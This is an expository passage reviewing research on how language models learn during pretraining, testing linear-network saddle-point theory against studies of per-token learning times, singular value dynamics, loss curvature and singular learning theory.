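With a single matrix, the error in each direction decays exponentially from the start of training, without any plateau, yet the total loss still follows a power law. A smooth total loss therefore doesn't imply that there are hidden steps. To find out whether there are any, we have to look at the parts of the loss separately.

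### A sigmoid for every token

The largest study of this kind, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), fits a sigmoid to the loss on each token. It used more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training data. Most of these runs are used to compare model sizes or amounts of data, but the main analysis over training time follows one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens.

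They took tokens from a validation set, each in its own context, and recorded the loss on each one at successive checkpoints. They then fitted a curve to each token's losses. The curve has four parameters: the starting level, the final level, the learning time τ at which the loss is halfway between them, and a sharpness λ. Each example token they show had similar learning times across three runs with different random seeds, which suggests that the timing depends mainly on the token and its context rather than on chance.

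The slope of each fitted curve is a pulse centred on τ. Wang and colleagues replaced all the pulses with their average, placed a copy at every learning time, and added the copies up. The sum closely matched the rate at which the total loss fell. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. The model tended to learn common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a short context before those that needed a long one. It learned general text early and code last.

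Part of this agreement is automatic, because if a curve fits the loss on each token well, the average of the curves has to fit the average loss. The copied pulse is a harder test, but still not very demanding, because almost any narrow pulse gives the same total when learning times are spread over a much longer period than a single pulse. The reconstruction is therefore good evidence that the learning times determine the shape of the loss curve, but weak evidence about the shape of each step.

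An experiment with artificial data adds support for the role of the learning times. The researchers trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions with one to ten operations. When all lengths were equally common, the total loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, although the loss on individual examples still fell in localised steps. The distribution of difficulty in the data had changed the shape of the total loss curve.

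They also used the learning times to speed up training. They trained a model with 290 million parameters and estimated when it learned each of a billion candidate tokens. They then resumed training from step 2,000, giving more weight to texts with many tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data. In the arithmetic task, a similar change made the model learn examples earlier but did not make the individual steps sharper. This shows that learning times are useful for choosing data, but they would be useful under many theories of why those times differ.

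### Do later steps take longer?

The linear theory predicts that later pulses are wider, which these measurements can test. In the two-layer solution, a mode's sigmoid has sharpness 2s, and its learning time is ln(s/u₀)/(2s). The product of the two, ln(s/u₀), is nearly the same for every mode, so a step that comes ten times later should be about ten times wider. On a logarithmic time axis, all the pulses would have about the same width.

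Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the average pulses looked very similar across 40 groups of tokens, sorted by learning time, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They aligned the pulses by shifting them along a linear time axis, without stretching them. Sharpness also had no strong relationship with learning time in the arithmetic task.

Their figures for different kinds of text also differ from the linear theory's prediction. Code has the latest average learning time, so the theory would give it the broadest steps, but its median sharpness is the highest of the seven categories, at 0.358, compared with 0.323 for general web text. This is only supporting evidence, because the differences between categories may be small compared with those within them.

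The simplest version of the linear theory, in which every mode starts growing at the beginning of training and each token depends on one mode, therefore predicts the wrong widths for the steps. There are several possible reasons. The gaps between checkpoints could make the earliest steps look wider than they are. The model was trained with Adam, which changes how growth depends on the size of the gradient. Some steps may begin only after the model has learned something else, as in the experiments on induction heads, so a late step could be short because its growth started late.

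The pulses may not have similar shapes. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* examined OLMo-2 models and found that the losses on individual tokens were often noisy and had no obvious common form. Averaging over many tokens can produce a tidy pulse even if few of the individual curves resemble it.

Even an excellent sigmoid fit would not show that training had passed a saddle point, because other processes give the same curve. For example, if an attention head splits its attention between two positions and the difference between their scores rises at a constant rate, the softmax turns that rise into an exact sigmoid. Wang and colleagues chose the sigmoid as a simple way to measure learning times and explicitly do not claim that the underlying growth is logistic. The plateau that Gibson and colleagues analysed looked like an escape from a saddle point, but a slight slope determined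 its length.

### Gradients that cancel

Another account of the loss curve starts from conflicts between examples. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that the loss falls quickly at first, then much more slowly after an abrupt change they call loss deceleration, usually after 4,000 to 6,000 steps. Plotted against training steps on logarithmic axes, the loss forms two nearly straight segments. They saw this in their own models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and in OLMo models of 1 billion and 7 billion.

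Larger models reach a lower loss before their improvement slows, and they improve faster afterwards. In the fitted curves, doubling the training time after the slowdown lowers the loss by 0.9% in the smallest model and by 3.6% in the largest.

To explain the slowdown, Mircea and colleagues compared the loss on each token at two points in training. The total improvement is the average size of these changes multiplied by the share that does not cancel out. During the slowdown, the average size fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which slowed progress by a factor of 1.5. The share that did not cancel out fell from 50% to 5%, which slowed it by a factor of 10. The gradients of different examples also became more strongly opposed, so improving the predictions for some tokens made those for others worse.

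This locates the slowdown but doesn't explain why the gradients conflict, and it is compatible with learning in steps. As in the earlier example of "ought to", errors in different contexts can cancel, causing a plateau that lasts until the model learns to use more of the context. But in a linear network with aligned modes, progress slows because the remaining modes are weak, and no mode undoes the progress of another. The extensive cancellation between tokens is therefore a reason to doubt that a language model's loss is simply a sum of independent sigmoids.

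### A softmax that keeps sharpening

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a power law from the softmax alone, without power laws in the data. It studies a single matrix followed by a softmax, trained to match a target that puts almost all the probability on the right answer for most inputs. The matrix soon points in the right direction, and after that, training mainly makes its scores larger.

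Let β be the typical size of the scores. Once β is large, most inputs have a clear winner, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from inputs whose top two scores are almost tied. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β, so the loss is too. Its slope is then proportional to 1/β², which gives

dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and the loss ∝ t^(−1/3).

Growth slows as the scores increase, whereas near a saddle point it speeds up as the weights increase. The law holds only while β is large but still far below its final value.

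The earlier 2026 paper located this bottleneck in the output layer, which computes the probabilities for the next token. A follow-up, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026), points to attention instead. It shows that any softmax in a model can produce the same exponent if it has to concentrate on a few options. In Pythia and OLMo models, the loss fell with an exponent close to 1/3 after the researchers subtracted a fitted constant. Late in training, the scores in some attention heads grew at about the predicted rate, while those in the output layer did not.

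They then trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to copy another model's output scores using squared error, which removes the output softmax from the loss. The output scores soon stopped growing, but some attention scores continued to grow, and the loss still fell with an exponent near 1/3. So the output softmax can't be the only bottleneck. This evidence is more specific than a fitted exponent alone, because a linear network with mode strengths of k^(−0.6) could produce the same exponent.

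The two explanations differ most in what they imply for a single example. In the one-softmax model, if an input has two nearly tied options, β has to grow about 18-fold for the loss to fall from 90% to 10% of its starting value, so training time has to grow about 6,000-fold. In the two-layer linear network with s/u₀ at one million, the loss on a mode falls from 90% to 10% while training time grows by only a third. The localised drops that Wang and colleagues measured look much more like the second case. But predictions in a real language model depend on many attention heads at once, and nobody has worked out what the one-third law implies for individual tokens in such a model.

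## Do the weights of language models change as the theory predicts?

The weights of language models change only partly as the theory predicts. Large singular values tend to grow faster than small ones, as they do in a deep linear network. But neighbouring layers align only weakly, and the singular vectors of the weight matrices seem to keep rotating long after the relative sizes of the singular values have settled.

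The loss curve alone can't show which process produced it, but the linear theory also makes six predictions about what happens inside a network during a plateau and the drop that follows.

| Prediction | Reason in the linear theory | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights turn before they grow | Tiny weights align with the modes while the loss is flat | Parts of a computation that form before they are useful |
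| Rank rises by one or a few at each drop | Each drop adds one or a few modes | Data with only a few strong directions |
| Strong directions grow first | Stronger modes grow at a higher rate | Weight decay, which favours large singular values |
| Adjacent layers grow together, in matching directions | Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights | Weight decay |
| The gradient is small and the loss curves downward in some direction | Training is near a saddle point | Gradients that cancel, and downward curvature that is always present |
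| The wait depends on the initialisation scale | Smaller weights need longer to grow | Few other theories give the same logarithm or power law |

### Large singular values pull ahead, but layers barely align

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the singular values of weight matrices in several kinds of network, including a 12-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles and Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Large singular values grew disproportionately fast, and their directions settled well before the end of training. When Yunis removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last, the transformer's loss changed little. These results support the prediction that strong directions grow first, although weight decay probably contributes, since increasing it made a few directions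 dominate the matrices more.

The evidence on rank is harder to interpret. Yunis measured the entropy of each matrix's singular values, which is high when the values are similar and low when a few dominate. This entropy generally fell during training, which seems to contradict the prediction that rank rises.

However, a linear network can behave in the same way. The exponential of the entropy, called the effective rank, is roughly the number of directions in use. A random matrix with 100 singular values of 0.01 has an effective rank of 100. If one singular value grows to 10, the effective rank falls to about 2, and if nine more do the same, it rises to about 11. If the singular values start at 0.1 instead, the effective rank falls from 100 to 20 and then to 16. In both cases, the rank of the change in the weights rises from 1 to 10. The falling entropy therefore neither supports nor contradicts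 the theory. Boix-Adserà and colleagues' measurements of the change in GPT-2's weights are more relevant. The rank of that change did rise, but gradually.

The results on alignment are less favourable to the theory. In a balanced linear network, each matrix writes to the hidden layer in the same directions that the next matrix reads from. Yunis measured the overlap between these directions on a scale from 0 to 1, where two random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.025 on average. In the 12-layer transformer, the strongest directions aligned weakly soon after training began, and the alignment then became more diffuse. In the Pythia models, only the strongest direction clearly aligned between neighbouring matrices, and this happened much later in the largest model.

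Yunis concludes that the mechanism differs from the one in the theory. The main exception to this mismatch was the alignment between query and key matrices, where we would most expect the linear account to hold because they have no activation function between them. Activation functions are probably not the only reason for the poor match elsewhere, since language models also don't start with balanced or tiny weights, and Adam doesn't preserve the balance between layers as gradient flow does.

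### Proportions settle before directions

In the linear theory, a mode's directions settle while its weights are tiny, and afterwards only its size changes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, found nearly the opposite order. They pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum to study the proportions separately from the overall size.

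In the smallest model, these proportions changed quickly during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. The changes then became about a hundred times smaller, and the loss began a long, slow decline. All four models showed this pattern, and GPT-2 showed it with Muon as well as AdamW.

The early phase fits the growth of strong modes. But the cosine similarity between each weight matrix and its final version kept rising long after the proportions among the singular values had settled. Cosine similarity ignores a matrix's overall size, so most of this later change must have come from singular vectors that were still rotating.

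This is evidence against the simplest linear account, but it is weaker than it looks, because weak modes barely affect the same measure. In the earlier linear network with modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, each weight matrix ends with singular values of 2, 1.41 and 1. When the network has learned the first two modes but none of the third, the cosine between each matrix's singular values and their final values is already 0.93. Many weak modes could therefore still be growing in GPT-2 after the proportions appear to have settled. Yunis's results also suggest that the strongest directions settle early.

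Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require saddle points: a step of a given size has less effect on a larger matrix. They prove for a one-layer transformer that, if its weights keep growing and its gradients stay bounded, each step eventually changes the proportions by no more than an amount proportional to η/‖W‖, where η is the learning rate and ‖W‖ is the size of the matrix.

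When a trained model learns a new subject, its weights also seem to change mostly by turning their singular vectors. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, continued training OLMo 2 models on mathematics, code and other material. The singular values hardly changed, and putting the original ones back into the adapted model left its quality the same, so the model must have learned through changes in the directions. In a linear network, a new subject would add modes, and some singular values should grow. The result contradicts this prediction for late training, although the learning rate was already low by then and fell to zero.

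### Weights that shrink and representations that contract

When a linear network's weights start small and aligned, a mode grows to its final strength and stays there. But when Borodin and colleagues compared 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models trained on 20 billion, 100 billion, 400 billion and 4 trillion tokens, the weight matrices were largest at around 100 billion tokens and smaller in the models trained on more. These models come from separate runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, so the comparison doesn't follow one model through time. However, Yunis also saw singular values shrink late in training within single Pythia runs.

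Weight decay could explain this shrinkage, so the shrinkage has little bearing on the linear theory of plateaus. But it matters for the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that the weights keep growing.

The attention matrices also developed a more complicated structure with longer training. After 20 billion tokens, the distribution of their singular values had a smooth tail of large values. From 100 billion tokens onward, it had outliers and several narrow peaks, which are groups of nearly equal singular values. A linear network would have such groups only if the data contained many modes of nearly equal strength, and nobody has checked whether this data does.

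Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied representations instead of weights. They ran OLMo-2 and Pythia models on many text sequences and calculated the effective rank of the final layer's activations at the last token of each sequence. While the learning rate was still warming up, the effective rank collapsed, and the models produced repetitive text, much as Gopalani and Hu observed. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold and later fell again, while the loss decreased almost steadily throughout training.

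The first two phases resemble the training of a linear network that leaves its first saddle point along one direction and then adds others. But there were no plateaus, and a linear network doesn't contract again after adding modes. Li and colleagues reproduce similar phases in small models trained with cross-entropy, when some tokens are much more common than others and the representation has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens.

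They also found that removing the ten strongest directions from OLMo-2 7B's representations lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice science exam only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%. So the abilities we care about in a language model need not depend on the strongest directions in its representations.

A path through weight space that mostly follows one direction is weak evidence that a model learns modes in sequence. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) reports that, in a GPT-2-style model with 51 million parameters, a single direction accounted for 78% to 81% of the squared distance each block had moved from its starting weights. Gradients from individual batches hardly pointed along this direction, but the accumulated AdamW updates did, so Xu attributes it to the optimiser. A random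 walk in a space with very many dimensions also gives a similar percentage by the same calculation (8/π², or 81%).

### Does the loss curve downward on a plateau?

At most of the saddle points in a linear network, the loss curves downward in some direction. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for downward curvature at more than 3,000 checkpoints of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters, and found it throughout pretraining. After learning rate warmup, the strongest downward curvature was generally less than a tenth of the strongest upward curvature.

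The ratio can be low at a saddle point. In a two-layer linear network that has learned some of its modes, the ratio at the saddle point is the strength of the next mode divided by twice the strength of the strongest. For modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, it is 1 at the first saddle point, before the network has learned any modes, then 0.25 at the second and 0.125 at the third. Cai and colleagues measured curvature after rescaling the weights as AdamW does, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with these.

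But if the loss curves downward almost all the time, including when it is falling steadily, then downward curvature during a plateau doesn't show that a saddle point caused the plateau. A saddle point could also cause a plateau without downward curvature, because deeper linear networks have non-strict saddle points, where the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction.

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) measured the curvature of the loss on a plateau while training a transformer with about 600,000 parameters. Each input string had K possible answers, and an extra token, the selector, showed which was correct. With K = 20, the model first ignored the selector and guessed among the 20 answers, which gives a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. The loss stayed there for thousands of steps and then fell sharply. On the plateau, the lowest curvature was about −0.005 and the highest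 about 2.8. After the model had learned the task, the lowest curvature was positive.

This supports the idea that the plateau was near a saddle point. The selector also began to affect the model's output about halfway through the plateau, so an internal change came before the loss dropped, as in silent alignment.

The way training left the plateau fits the linear account less well. Successive weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions until the drop, when they became strongly aligned. Gradient flow would have kept the weights growing in a consistent direction. It also predicts that a higher learning rate shortens the wait, but raising the rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened it from 2,100 steps to 7,550. Sahasrabudhe suggests that gradient noise kept pushing the model back. Most of these results come from a single random seed. A linear network never left this plateau, because the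 answer depends on a nonlinear combination of the string and the selector.

No comparable evidence exists yet for a language model that reaches a plateau while training on ordinary text. Cai and colleagues did not examine plateaus separately. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) covers OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, but it estimates only the strongest upward curvature, which affects whether training is stable but can't be used to identify a saddle point.

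### Changing the starting weights

The most informative experiment would be to vary the initialisation scale and check whether the plateau's length follows the depth law. If the starting weights made no difference, as in Gibson and colleagues' theory of induction heads, slow growth from small weights could not be the cause of the plateau. The experiment would need to use plain gradient descent, because Adam can hide the effect even when the linear account is right.

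None of the language-model measurements above provides this test. Yunis varied the initialisation scale from 0.001 to 1 times the usual size, but in a simple fully connected network that classified photographs. Smaller initial weights gave slightly stronger alignment between layers, as the linear theory predicts, but we can't infer from this how long a language model's plateau would last.

### Counting the ways to change a network for free

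Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, is another way to understand learning in stages. It focuses on how many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same. The more such changes there are, the more degenerate the loss is around those weights.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how degenerate the loss is near a minimum. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. For a single weight with loss w², the range of such settings is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. For w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ = ¼. For two weights with loss a² + b², λ = 1. The two-weight network with loss (1 − ab)² has λ = ½ at its minima, because moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change the loss. A lower λ therefore means a more degenerate loss and, in this sense, a simpler model.

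The theory predicts jumps as the amount of data n increases. Bayesian inference favours the region of weight space with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ ln n.

Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but a coefficient 10 higher. Bayesian inference favors the simpler region until n reaches about 9,100, and the more accurate one after that. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so applying this to training is an analogy.

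In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. At each checkpoint, they sampled nearby weights, favouring those with low loss, and calculated how much the loss rose on average. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing. The first version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), gives the changes in each stage.

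| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | To attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
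| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No clear change found |

Most of these boundaries are hard to see in the loss, which measures only how well the model predicts at its current weights. The coefficient depends on the shape of the loss around those weights. A new component can change that shape before it improves many predictions. For example, previous-token heads are of limited use until induction heads form.

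For most stages, this account and the saddle account seem to describe the same events. A linear network computes a more complex function each time it learns a mode, and the coefficient rose in four of the five stages. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that studying degeneracy could help extend the theory of linear networks to transformers. The two accounts also differ in scope, since singular learning theory doesn't predict how the starting weights affect the length of a plateau.

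The coefficient may also detect changes that measures of curvature miss. Hoogland and colleagues found this in a second transformer, trained on linear regression, where statistics based on second derivatives did not show the stage boundaries clearly. Second derivatives can't distinguish a direction in which the loss is perfectly flat from one in which it grows like w⁴.

The language model departs from the linear account in the third stage. The coefficient fell while the loss was still decreasing, so the model became simpler, whereas saddle-to-saddle training only adds complexity. Singular learning theory usually describes a model moving to more accurate and more complex regions, which doesn't explain the fall either. Hoogland and colleagues note that the formula above would also favour a lower coefficient at the same loss, but they have no full explanation. They show that the coefficient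 and the model's abilities changed at about the same times, but not that one caused the other.
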